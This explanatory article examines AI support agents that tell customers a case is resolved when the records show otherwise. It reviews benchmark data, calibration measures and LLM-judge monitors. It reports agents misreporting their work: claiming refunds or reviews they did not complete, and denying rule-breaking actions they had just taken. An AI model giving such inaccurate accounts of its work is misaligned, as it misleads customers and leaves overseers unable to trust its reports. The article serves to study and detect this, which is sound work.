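# Why AI support agents confidently close cases they have mishandled, and whether confidence scores can detect it

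## How a support agent closes a case and what its confidence score means

An AI support agent is a language model that handles a company's customer service conversations. It writes to the customer and can use tools, which are programs that look up or change the company's records. With the right tools, it can cancel an order, move a flight booking or start a refund without help from staff. A written policy sets out what it may do. When the conversation is over, the agent or the software around it marks the case as resolved.

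Sometimes the agent tells the customer the problem is solved when the records show it isn't. For example, the refund may never have started, may have gone to the wrong card, or may have covered only one of two items. A natural defence is to give every closed case a confidence score, which is meant to be the probability that the agent handled the case correctly, and to have staff check the cases with low scores. This works only if the mishandled cases get the low scores. Scores can match the agent's success rate on average without being any lower for mishandled cases than for correctly handled ones.

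### One refund, from message to closed case

For example, a customer might tell an online shop that their headphones arrived broken and ask for a refund. The rules in this example come from a simulated shop built to test support agents in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024).

1. The customer's message arrives. The agent confirms who the customer is, through an email address or a name and postcode, and works out which order and which item the message refers to.
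2. The agent consults the policy. The shop takes returns only on orders with the status "delivered", and it pays refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card that the customer already has.
3. Once the customer has agreed to the details, the agent makes a tool call. It sends the return tool an order number, a list of items and a payment method.
4. The shop's software runs the call and sends back a tool result. This is either an error or the updated order, now with the status "return requested".
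5. The agent writes a closing message, something like "Your refund has been processed. Is there anything else I can help with?"
6. The customer leaves, and the case goes down as resolved.

The trajectory of a case consists of its messages, tool calls and tool results. The outcome is whether the agent handled the case correctly, judged by the records or by later events rather than by what the agent said.

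The closing message can differ from the records in several ways. An agent can write the message without making the tool call, or continue after an error as if the call had worked. It can also name the wrong item or gift card in the call. The tool result then looks like a success, because the software checks whether the shop allows the return but cannot check whether the customer wanted it. Even the correct call in this example only changes the order's status to "return requested", so "Your refund has been processed" is premature because no money has moved yet.

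Some of these gaps are much easier to find than others. Software can catch a missing call or an ignored error by comparing the closing message with the tool log. When the agent returns the wrong item, the log is clean from end to end, and only somebody who knows what the customer asked for can spot the mistake. A request with several parts adds another way to go wrong. Yao and colleagues reproduce a conversation in which the agent announces that an exchange has been "successfully processed", after which the exchange of the second item fails. (The shop allows one exchange call per order, so an agent has to collect all the items before it makes the call.)

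A failed case is a false success if the agent claims to have finished it, and an honest failure if the agent admits that it could not finish or hands the case to a person.

Most of the risk comes from tool calls that change records. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Amazon, compared trajectories with a reference solution and counted mismatches separately for steps that change records and steps that only read them. With Claude Sonnet 4 on airline cases, each extra mismatch in the number of record-changing steps cut the odds of success by 96%, against 19% for a mismatch in reading steps. Record-changing steps made up only 14–18% of all steps. Part of this difference comes from the grading, since an extra change alters the records that the grader compares. Still, a long and mostly sensible trajectory can fail because of a single call.

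### What a score can refer to

*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares the three sources of confidence scores. The first is the agent's own statement of its confidence, in words or numbers, when asked ("I am 95% sure this is resolved"). The second is token probabilities, which are the probabilities the model assigns to each word or word fragment as it writes. High values count as confidence. The third is agreement between repeated runs, measured as the share of attempts at the same case that end the same way.

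All of these methods have practical drawbacks. Many of the strongest commercial models do not consistently expose their token probabilities. Running a long conversation several times is expensive, and if the agent has access to live records, a second run could start a second refund unless the company works on a copy of its database. Asking the agent how confident it is is cheap and works with any model, but Oh and colleagues point out that there is no theory of why the answer should be right.

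Interpreting a confidence score also requires knowing whether it refers to a sentence, a step or the eventual outcome of the case, because confidence in these can differ widely. "Your refund has been processed" is a likely sentence at the end of a refund conversation, so its token probabilities may be high whether or not a refund exists. Confidence in a step concerns one decision, such as whether a tool call and its arguments are right. Confidence in the outcome covers the whole case, including the parts that the agent never saw.

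Oh and colleagues make the last distinction precise by separating the uncertainty of a single turn from that of a whole trajectory. Using entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, they write the total over $T$ turns as a sum, which in simplified notation reads

$$U(\text{trajectory}) = U(\text{request}) + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\,U(\text{action}_t) + U(\text{reply}_t)\,\big]$$

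where each term is conditional on what came before. "Reply" covers whatever comes back from the customer or from a tool. The agent's token probabilities bear only on the action terms. They leave out the doubt about what the customer originally meant and about whether the customer's answers are accurate.

An agent that is right 98% of the time at each of ten steps, with independent errors, gets all ten right only about 82% of the time. Real errors are not independent, which can make step-by-step scores even more misleading. If the agent picks the wrong customer order at the start, every later step may be sensible for that order and may deserve a high score when judged alone.

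For a company deciding whether to reopen a closed case, the outcome is what counts.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a company has $N$ closed cases and later learns how each one turned out. Let $p_i$ be the confidence score of case $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the agent handled the case correctly and 0 if it did not. The base rate is the share of cases the agent handled correctly.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency: of the cases scored 80%, about 80% should turn out correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the cases into groups with similar scores, takes the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

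$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\,\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of cases in group $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ their success rate and $\text{conf}_b$ their average score. Zero is perfect.

Discrimination is the ability of a score to rank successful cases above failed ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures it. In practice it is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half:

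$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{C + \tfrac{1}{2}T}{n_+ \, n_-}$$

With $n_+$ successes and $n_-$ failures, there are $n_+ n_-$ pairs of one success and one failure. $C$ is the number of these pairs in which the success has the higher score, and $T$ is the number in which the scores are tied. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 means every success outranks every failure. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged, even though doing so ruins calibration.

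The Brier score is the mean squared difference between score and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If the real chance of success is $q$ and the forecaster reports $p$, the expected penalty is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which is smallest at $p = q$. An agent therefore can't improve its expected Brier score by overstating its confidence.

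A pair of imaginary agents shows how the measures come apart. Both close 1,000 cases and get 800 right.

Agent A reports 95% confidence in every case. All its cases therefore fall into one group, with average confidence 0.95 and success rate 0.80, so its ECE is 0.15. Its successes and failures all have the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. Its Brier score is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.95² = 0.1825.

The company can now recalibrate agent A by using past cases with known outcomes to map its raw scores to more accurate probabilities. Here, that means replacing each 95% with 80%. The ECE drops to zero and the Brier score improves to 0.16. Agent A is now perfectly calibrated, but its scores still can't help anyone find the 200 failures, because all 1,000 cases have the same score.

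Agent B assigns 95% confidence to 700 cases, of which 665 are correct, and 45% to the other 300, of which 135 are correct. Its confidence matches its success rate in both groups, so its ECE is also zero, but its AUROC is about 0.83. Pairing each of its 800 successes with each of its 200 failures gives 160,000 pairs. The success has the higher score in 109,725 of them (665 × 165), and another 45,550 are ties, which count as half. The Brier score is 0.1075.

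| | Agent A | Agent A, remapped | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores given | 95% on all cases | 80% on all cases | 95% on 700, 45% on 300 |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.1825 | 0.16 | 0.1075 |

Agent B's low-scored group of 300 cases contains 165 of its 200 failures, while a random 300 of agent A's cases would contain about 60 failures. But agent B scored the other 35 failures at 95%, and staff who check the low-scored group will also review 135 cases that needed no attention. These counts don't show whether the check is worth its cost.

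Quoting the base rate for every case gives a Brier score of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Agent B improves on this by 0.0525, entirely by separating the cases.

Real agents can also have similar calibration but differ in how well their confidence separates successes from failures. In Princeton's *Benchmark* table for a set of simulated airline cases, two agents have nearly the same ECE (0.18 and 0.19) but AUROCs of 0.52 and 0.75. The agent with the near-chance AUROC has the better Brier score (0.19 against 0.22), probably because it succeeded more often (81% of the time against 68%). So one can't infer much about detection from a Brier score without also knowing the base rate. The set has only 26 distinct tasks, which makes each AUROC rather uncertain.

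According to Princeton's *Methodology*, the project publishes one minus the ECE and one minus the Brier score, so that higher is better throughout those tables.

### How τ-bench and τ²-bench decide whether a case succeeded

All these measures require a known outcome for every case, which real support desks often don't have. Researchers therefore rely heavily on simulated service desks, especially τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench, both from Sierra, a company that sells AI support agents.

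In a τ-bench task, a second language model plays the customer, following a hidden instruction that describes who the customer is and what they want. The agent being tested has a policy document and tools connected to a mock database, and it learns what the customer wants only through the conversation. The tasks fall into two domains. Retail covers orders, returns and exchanges, with 500 customers and 1,000 orders on file. Airline covers booking, changing and cancelling flights, with 500 customers and 2,000 reservations. When the conversation ends, a program grades the task as a pass or a fail by comparing the final state of the database with the state a correct solution would have produced. For some tasks, it also checks that the agent gave the customer a required piece of information.

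This design suits the study of false success because the grade depends very little on what the agent claims. An agent that writes a polished closing message still fails if the order has the wrong status. Yao and colleagues call a passing grade necessary but not sufficient for good service, since an agent can leave the right records after skipping a confirmation that the policy requires. The same problem affects tasks where the agent should change nothing. If the policy forbids a compensation voucher, an agent that promises one but never issues it still leaves the correct records.

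*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) kept both domains and added telecom, where the customer can act too. For example, when a customer reports that mobile data has stopped working, the agent can switch on roaming in the company's records, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode on the phone. The simulated customer has 30 tools for reading and changing the state of a mock phone, and the agent has 13 for the company's side. The grader checks the final state, such as whether the phone now has service. The agent can't inspect the phone and depends on the customer's reports, so it is harder for it to be sure that it has closed the case correctly.

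A program assembles the telecom tasks from small faults with known fixes and verifies that each combination is solvable. This yields 2,285 tasks, from which Barres and colleagues drew a balanced set of 114. Retail has 115 tasks and airline has 50. In the original experiments, GPT-4.1 passed 74% of retail tasks, 56% of airline tasks and 34% of telecom tasks. Its telecom score was 18 points higher when it controlled the phone itself instead of guiding a customer.

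Models have improved a lot since then. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) presents a Japanese version of the three domains, on which Claude Fable 5 passed 91% of airline, 85% of retail and 99% of telecom attempts. High pass rates make confidence scores harder to study because they leave fewer failures to detect. In the same study, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 failed only 6 of 342 telecom attempts, too few for an AUROC to mean much.

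### Faults in the benchmarks

Mistakes in these benchmarks affect every result from them, and several audits have found many. Cuadron and colleagues checked the airline and retail tasks by hand. Wrong answer keys limited the best achievable score to roughly 70% in airline and 92% in retail. One key required the agent to exchange an item for the identical item, which the shop's policy forbids. Another required a $150 voucher that the airline's policy did not allow. Cuadron and colleagues also judged 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions too vague. For example, a customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the grader accepts only one of them. τ²-bench reused both domains without fixing these faults. Repairing the tasks raised GPT-5's airline score from 45% to 79% with no change to the agent.

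This matters even more for confidence scores than for pass rates. If an agent handles every airline case correctly and reports 100% confidence each time, but 30% of its cases are marked as failures because the answer keys are wrong, its ECE is 0.30 and it looks badly overconfident. Its AUROC is 0.5, and better self-knowledge could not raise it, because nothing in the conversation shows which keys are wrong. Vague instructions distort the scores in a similar way, because the agent's choice of card then passes or fails by luck.

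The tasks have been repaired in stages. Princeton's airline figures use only the 26 tasks that its researchers consider clean. Sierra's March 2026 announcement of *𝜏³-Bench* describes corrections to all three domains, many taken from the Amazon audit. But Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of airline and retail tasks were still invalid. In one, the customer wants a flight of three hours or less, but the answer key contains a journey of seven and a half hours. They may have missed a few more, because they looked for invalid tasks mainly among those that one model kept failing.

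The same study found a flaw in how the benchmark calculates scores. When an agent returns an empty reply or a garbled tool call, the software retries up to three times and then drops the attempt from the average. This hardly affects strong models, but Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, scored 93% even though half of its airline attempts ended with empty replies. Counting those attempts as failures lowered its score to 29%. Dropping them also removes failures from the data used to study confidence in weaker models.

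The simulated customer also makes mistakes. Barres and colleagues had annotators read conversations from each domain and found simulator errors in 47% of airline, 40% of retail and 16% of telecom conversations. Most were harmless, but 13%, 12% and 6% of conversations, respectively, contained errors serious enough to prevent success. Simulator errors can also make the task too easy. *SEATauBench* (2026), which translates the benchmark into Southeast Asian languages, has an error label for customers who do this by revealing information they should have withheld.

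This distorts some results more than others, depending on the simulator and the language. GLM-5.2 failed 63 retail attempts on the Japanese version, and a language model that read each trajectory attributed 36 of the failures to the simulated customer, 23 to the agent and 4 to the grading. Japanese is probably a bad case, because the simulator followed its guidelines less faithfully in Japanese than in English. Still, an agent can hardly be expected to lower its confidence when it fails because the customer misstated the request.

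On balance, telecom results deserve the most trust and older airline results the least. Comparisons between two scores on the same tasks are also safer than absolute levels of overconfidence, which wrong answer keys inflate. It remains unclear how real customers would change the numbers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) tests this by replacing the simulator with people on 165 τ-bench tasks, while keeping the agent and the grading the same. However, each case still ends with the conversation, whereas a real customer may learn only from next month's card statement that a refund never came.

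## Agents that report actions they did not complete

τ²-bench grades a case mainly on the final state of the records, so comparing the grade with the agent's closing message shows how often agents claim success after failing. Advani (2026) made this comparison in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, using 9,876 trajectories from the benchmark's public leaderboard. The trajectories came from eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The agents failed 1,730 cases and, by Advani's count, claimed success in 616 of them.

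### How often agents claim success after failing

Advani sorted the failures by searching each closing message for two sets of phrases. The first set contains phrases that signal completion, such as "successfully", "has been" or "all set". The second contains phrases that signal an admission or a handover, such as "I cannot", "unable to process" or "transferring you to a human". A failure counts as a false success if the message contains phrases from only the first set, as an honest failure if it contains phrases from only the second, and as ambiguous if it contains both or neither.

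| Domain | Conversations | Failures | False success (share of failures) | Honest failure | Ambiguous | False successes among all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% | about 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% (616) | 44% (753) | 21% (361) | about 6% |

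The overall 6% is an average over very different domains. For a support desk that handles refunds and bookings, the 10% in airline and retail is more relevant.

The phrase search is crude. "Your request has been denied" contains "has been", so it would count as a false success. "Your refund has been processed, and I am sorry for the trouble" contains an apology from the other set, so it would count as ambiguous even if no refund exists. To check the labels, a human annotator read 200 failures, half labelled false success and half honest failure, and agreed with 91.5% of the labels. In 11 of the 17 disagreements, the annotator found the message ambiguous. The check left out the 361 cases that the search had labelled ambiguous, some of which are probably false successes.

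The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The two Claude models were at 30–35%, and the Gemini models and GLM-5 at roughly 40–50%. These figures pool the three domains, so a model that failed mostly in telecom would show a lower share than one that failed mostly in retail. They also don't show how many customers each model misled, which also depends on how often it failed.

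Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out its reasoning before it replies, and Advani read this reasoning in the false successes. The model explained why the action should have worked, then reported it as done without checking the records. Its reasoning averaged 1,274 characters in these cases, against 486 for the other models. This finding covers only one model on one benchmark. However, an agent that had changed the wrong booking would also see a normal-looking tool result and might reason in much the same way.

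### What counts as a false success

Advani describes false success as claiming an action that did not happen, but the phrase search does not use the tool log. An agent that returns the wrong item and accurately reports the return gets the same label as an agent that reports a refund it never issued. The 616 cases therefore include both invented actions and real actions that were wrong or incomplete.

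Purely invented actions may be much rarer. In a test of banking agents, *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports that agents explicitly claimed an action they had not taken in only 0.1% of episodes. The opposite error was common there. In 26% of the 287 episodes in which an agent broke a rule, two LLM judges agreed that it had denied the very action it had just carried out. (An LLM judge is a language model that reads a trajectory and assesses it.)

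Other tests have found more invented actions. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), which tests voice agents on simulated phone calls, lists 27 explanations of failures in which the agent said, without proper support, that an action was complete or that the records were in a certain state. In 14 of them, the claim had no tool evidence, and in 4 it contradicted a tool result. In the other 9, the claim was premature or misstated existing records. The mix of unsupported claims seems to vary a lot between tasks and agents.

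Errors in the benchmark also inflate the count of false successes. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ²-bench customer who asked to cancel two reservations and wanted to know the total cost of the remaining flights. The agent cancelled both and correctly added $402 and $306 to get $708. The grader failed the agent because the answer key required the number 1628. Advani's method would count an agent's truthful report of such a cancellation as a false success.

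About 22% of the airline and retail conversations in Advani's data failed, and Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the tasks in these domains were invalid even after repairs. If agents usually fail invalid tasks, those tasks could account for a large part of the failures. These failures would also tend to be classified as false successes, because an agent that has done the right thing has no reason to admit failure.

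### Evidence that does not depend on the wording

AppWorld is a benchmark in which coding agents use simulated personal apps to run errands such as sending a payment, editing a playlist or placing an order. When an agent finishes, it writes "success" or "fail" into a database field, and a program separately tests whether the apps ended up in the right state. False reports of success can therefore be counted without interpreting the agent's wording.

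Two of the four agent designs in the AppWorld data always wrote "success" when they finished, so Advani excluded them. The other two produced 1,879 failures with a recorded status, and the agent had written "success" in 1,425 of them (75.8%). These two designs wrote "success" about 2,000 times in all, so roughly 70% of their success reports were false.

These runs used GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, which are far behind today's models, so the 75.8% is a poor guide to how often current agents do this. But the result shows that false success is not just an artifact of the phrase search. The share was highest on the easiest tasks (88%) and lowest on the hardest (70%). In a typical false success, the agent read a lot of data, changed little or nothing, and then reported that the task was done.

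Newer models still misreport their work, at least outside customer service. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, on reviewing sets of documents or code. Logs recorded which files each agent opened. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, it claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention that the review was incomplete. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file.

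A file review involves many repetitive steps that an agent might skip, whereas a refund takes only a few, so we can't apply the file-review rates to a support desk. The agent already had the information for an accurate report in its context but often didn't use it, and that finding does apply to support.

### Why telecom may be different

In telecom, the customer can see whether the phone works. If the agent wrongly says mobile data is back, the customer can correct it before the conversation ends. The agent then has to keep trying or hand the case over, which is consistent with the 79% of telecom failures in which the agent did not falsely claim success. Advani hypothesizes that this kind of independent check suppresses false success.

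Telecom alone, with 15 false successes, can't establish this, because it differs from airline and retail in other ways. Fewer of its failures should come from wrong answer keys, and its simulated customers made fewer mistakes. Either difference would reduce the number of correct closings labelled as false successes.

A better test would count false successes on the same tasks with and without a customer at the phone who can check, using Barres and colleagues' two versions of telecom. This would help separate the effect of the customer's check from that of the rest of the domain.

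Even if the hypothesis is right, refunds get little protection, because the customer usually can't see during the conversation whether the money is on its way.

### Asking another language model to check

Real support desks have no answer key, so companies often use an LLM judge to read the conversation and decide whether the agent did its job. Advani tested how well five judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) could distinguish roughly 100 false successes from a similar number of true ones. Each judge gave a verdict with a confidence level, which Advani converted into a score.

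The best AUROC was 0.64, from Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed. None of the other four judges scored above 0.58 under any prompt. Telling the judges to work through a checklist or go turn by turn made little difference. Giving three of them the task specification, including the list of expected actions, didn't help much either. Sonnet scored 0.63 with it, and the other two scored about 0.53.

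Advani argues that judges take confident closing language as evidence of completion. Three judges scored conversations with completion phrases 0.27–0.36 points lower on a 0-to-1 failure scale than conversations with admissions of failure, regardless of the actual outcome. They also consistently rated failures that the agent admitted as more likely to be failures than those it reported as successes.

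This explanation is probably incomplete. Some of the gap is reasonable, because an agent that says "I cannot process this" has given the judge good reason to think the task failed. Removing the closing message raised Sonnet's AUROC only from 0.58 to 0.64, and removing everything the agent wrote to the customer gave 0.61. If confident wording were the main problem, hiding it should have fixed most of the problem.

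*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) reports a randomized experiment in which judges saw the same code changes with and without the agent's final message. The message did not significantly increase acceptance of failed work for any of the three judges with complete data. A code change gives a judge more evidence than a refund conversation does, so the final message could still matter more in customer service.

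### Newer judges

The models Advani used as judges are now old. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) ran 2,160 airline and retail conversations on τ²-bench, with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini as agents. A small judge, GPT-4.1-mini, passed 92.3% of the conversations that the benchmark failed. It gave the same verdict on a second reading 98.2% of the time, so its consistency was not evidence of its accuracy.

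Two people then labelled 120 of the conversations, and Im tested stronger judges on these, including GPT-5.6 Sol. In 11 of the conversations, the agent had made a change it should not have made, such as cancelling a reservation against policy. In 55, the agent had done everything right.

| Check | Forbidden changes caught (of 11) | Correct conversations wrongly failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, without the policy | 1 | 1 |
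| GPT-5.6 Sol, without the policy | 5 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the policy | 11 | 40 |
| Simple rule on the log of changes | 11 | 2 |

The newer judge is clearly better than the small one when neither has the policy, but it still passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also rejected most of the correct conversations, so it would be of little use for choosing which cases staff should review.

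The simple rule uses no language model. It flags a conversation if the task called for a change to the records and the log contains none, or if the log contains a change the task didn't call for. Its perfect score overstates how well it works, because the group of 11 included only conversations with an unexpected change, which the rule is designed to detect. People judged the agent's decision about whether to change the records to be wrong in 53 conversations, and the rule missed 29 of these. In most of the misses, the agent made an expected change with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

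Applying the rule also requires knowing whether a change should happen. Im took this information from the benchmark's answer key and suggests that companies could specify it for each type of request. That would work for requests that always or never lead to a change, but not for cancellations, because whether the agent should cancel depends on the customer's ticket and circumstances.

Judges may also do worse as agents improve. Li had three judges assess code changes from 35 coding agents. GPT-6 Sol, the strictest judge, wrongly accepted 40% of the median agent's failed changes, with rates for individual agents ranging from 2% to 69%. On the same tasks, all three judges tended to accept failures from stronger agents more often than those from weaker agents. A stronger agent's mistakes may look more like correct work. The study was observational, and the judges saw only the code change and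 the problem description.

However, even a small judge does well on some faults. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated refund desk and made copies of correct runs with one fault each, such as a skipped eligibility check or a wrong refund amount. A small model that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 33 of 100 correct runs. When a fault left the reply unchanged, the model flagged the faulty copy no more often than the correct original.

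The same model was then given every step and told to check each one. It caught all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and raised no false alarms on the 100 correct runs. But it was still bad at checking the reply itself. Of four invented promises that Mohammadi added to replies, it reliably caught one and flagged the other three in only one of 42 cases.

In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), judges with criteria written for each task generally noticed when an agent claimed something its tool calls didn't support. One agent wrote in an email that a handbook was attached, but its tool call contained no attachment.

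The results conflict less than they seem to because the judges had different tasks. Inserted faults break a short written procedure, and a judge can easily see a missing attachment in the call. In τ²-bench, the agent often makes a valid-looking call with the wrong contents, and the judge has to work out what the customer wanted and what the policy allowed. Judges therefore seem most useful for checking specific claims against the log, and much worse at assessing whether a case went well overall.

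### A classifier that only looks at words

Advani also trained much simpler detectors on labelled trajectories. They count words and pairs of words, give more weight to the distinctive ones, and learn which are associated with false success. On tasks absent from the training data, two versions reached AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.85. A small neural language model trained for the same purpose did no better. The simpler detectors score a conversation in about a millisecond, while an LLM judge takes about four seconds.

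The obvious worry is circularity. Advani used words in the closing message to label the false successes, so a detector that reads the same words might just be rediscovering the labelling rule. Advani gives three replies:

- Removing the detector's 30 most important words and phrases lowered its AUROC by only 0.001.
- A detector trained on everything except the closing message still reached 0.92, against 0.93 for one trained only on the closing message.
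- In AppWorld, the labels came from a database field and the detector saw only the sequence of tool calls. It reached 0.95 on new tasks.

The last reply is the strongest, although its detector separated false successes from honest failures rather than from true successes. The other two leave some room for doubt. By definition, every false success contains a completion phrase and no admission, but true successes don't have to. Some true successes end in a correct refusal or handover, and the detector that compares them with false successes can rule them out from phrases like "I cannot" or "to a human", which are among its most important features. A company that wants to find bad closings among confident ones faces a harder problem, and the AUROC for it could be lower.

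Advani reports that if staff have time to review only the 10% of conversations with the highest scores, the detector finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge finds 13%. Half of the conversations the detector picks are false alarms.

These two percentages come from different mixes of cases. The share of false successes in a set follows from the other figures:

$$\text{share of false successes} = \frac{\text{precision} \times \text{review rate}}{\text{recall}}$$

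Precision is the share of reviewed cases that are false successes, and recall is the share of all false successes that the review finds. Multiplying precision by the share of cases reviewed, then dividing by recall, gives the share of all cases that are false successes. This is 0.50 × 0.10 / 0.72, or about 7%, for the detector and 0.58 × 0.10 / 0.13, or about 45%, for the judge. When 45% of cases are false successes, even a perfect judge that picks 10% of cases can find only about 22% of the false successes.

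The judge still does badly after a correction for this. Its hit rate and false-alarm rate suggest that it would find about 16% of the false successes in a set where they make up 7% of cases. The detector's 72% is also too favourable, because its figures at the different review rates imply an AUROC above 0.9, which matches the easier test, where the same tasks appeared in training. At an AUROC of 0.83, the detector would find about 45% of them, assuming that its scores for good and bad cases follow bell curves of equal width. So the detector probably beats the judge by about three to one rather than five or six to one.

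The detector also needs labelled cases from the domain where it will be used. When Advani trained it on airline cases and tested it on retail cases, or the reverse, the AUROC fell below 0.70. Adding 50 labelled false successes and 50 honest failures from the new domain raised the simplest version's AUROC to 0.79, and adding 100 of each raised it to 0.83. The more complex version got worse with the added cases, which suggests that it overfitted the small sample. If 10% of conversations are false successes, finding 100 of them requires checking the outcomes of about 1,000 conversations.

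Wording also changes as companies replace their models. A detector trained on conversations from 2024 models scored 0.73 on conversations from newer models. Rewording honest failures to sound confident changed the verdicts of both the detector and the judges in about a fifth to a quarter of cases.

Advani recommends using the detector to choose cases for review rather than as an automatic monitor. Advani favours comparing the trajectory directly with the records when the stakes are high.

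### Right records, broken procedure

An agent can also leave the right records after doing something wrong along the way. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for this in the τ-bench successes of GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3. They kept a success only if the agent met six conditions:

- it followed the policy;
- it described the policy correctly;
- it reported data accurately;
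- its claims about its actions matched what it did;
- it respected the customer's wishes;
- it answered the customer's questions.

| Agent | Retail: right records | Retail: all six conditions too | Airline: right records | Airline: all six conditions too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

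Between 27% and 78% of the cases counted as successes broke at least one condition, depending on the agent and domain. In retail, Mistral ranked above Kimi when only the records counted, but below it when the procedure counted too. Mistral often got the data wrong, for example by miscalculating refunds or making up flight details.

GPT-5 judged the conversations, including its own. The researchers read all 131 airline successes that it flagged and confirmed about 94–95% of them. The judge therefore raised few false alarms, but the researchers did not read the unflagged successes in the same way, so it isn't clear how many violations it missed. A badly described rule also counts the same as a forbidden refund.

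Im's two annotators agreed on policy compliance in 65% of conversations, and in 74% after settling on a narrower criterion, so the exact percentages in the table would probably shift with a stricter or more lenient reader. Still, *Willful Disobedience* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet trajectories with a perfect grade on τ²-bench, 48 broke at least one procedural rule.

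Some of the violations Cao and colleagues found are unfulfilled claims. GPT-5 repeatedly told customers that it would carry out an action once they confirmed it, then made no tool call. By the judge's count, the agent's statements about its actions did not match what it did in 7% of GPT-5's airline conversations and 21% of Mistral's, counting both passed and failed cases. The simulated customer caused some of these mismatches by ending the conversation in the same message that confirmed the action, which left the agent no chance to act.

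A case in which the agent reports an action it did not complete still passes if no change was due, although the customer may leave expecting something that will never happen. Advani searched only the failed cases, so the 616 include none of these.

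## How support companies decide that a case is resolved

Real cases have no answer key, so a company has to infer from what happens afterwards whether its agent handled one correctly. Often the customer reads the last message and leaves without replying, so companies need a rule for counting these cases. The rule matters because they use the resulting counts to calculate what they pay for agents, compare products and decide how many staff they need.

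### The rules for Fin and Zendesk

Fin and the customer service software company Zendesk both offer AI support agents and charge for resolutions. Fin was called Intercom until May 2026, when the company took its agent's name, according to ITPro's *Salesforce buys Fin for $3.6bn*. Salesforce (2026) has since announced an agreement to buy the company.

Intercom counts a confirmed resolution when the customer indicates that Fin's last answer helped, for example by writing "Ok thanks". It counts an assumed resolution when the customer leaves without asking for more help. Intercom charges the same price for both.

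Zendesk introduced new rules on 18 May 2026. After 72 hours without a follow-up from the customer, Zendesk uses a language model to judge from the conversation whether the agent satisfactorily resolved the request. If so, Zendesk calls the case a verified resolution and charges for it. If not, the case becomes a "contained" resolution, which is free.

| | Fin | Zendesk's AI agents |
|---|---|---|
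| Customer confirms | Confirmed resolution | No separate rule |
| Customer goes silent after an answer | Assumed resolution | Verified or contained, depending on the model's verdict |
| Waiting period | None stated in the pricing rules | 72 hours |
| Check by a model | None required | A language model reads the conversation text |
| Customer returns | Intercom cancels the charge if the customer reopens the same conversation, even in a later billing period | A follow-up within 72 hours prevents the count; the rules mention no later reversal |
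| Price | $0.99 per resolution | Drawn from a monthly allowance, with prices from the sales team |

A user in bosbeest's forum thread, *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, says Fin's waiting period is 24 hours. Zendesk's period used to be shorter for some agents. Under the older rules in its *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, the model judged certain chat conversations two hours after the first message, unless the company chose a longer period.

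The Zendesk allowance is worth $2 to $10 per staff seat per month, depending on the plan. Once a company uses it up, Zendesk either charges for further resolutions or pauses the AI agent, depending on which the company chooses.

Intercom counts a case as resolved if the customer gets an answer from Fin and doesn't ask for more help, even if a member of staff then joins the conversation. Intercom misstated this rule at an event in May 2025 and corrected it after bosbeest (2025) complained in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*. A case can also count as resolved after the customer asks for a person, if Fin responds by collecting more information, as some companies configure it to do, and the customer stops replying. This seems to conflict with the same help page's promise that Intercom never charges when a customer explicitly asks for a person.

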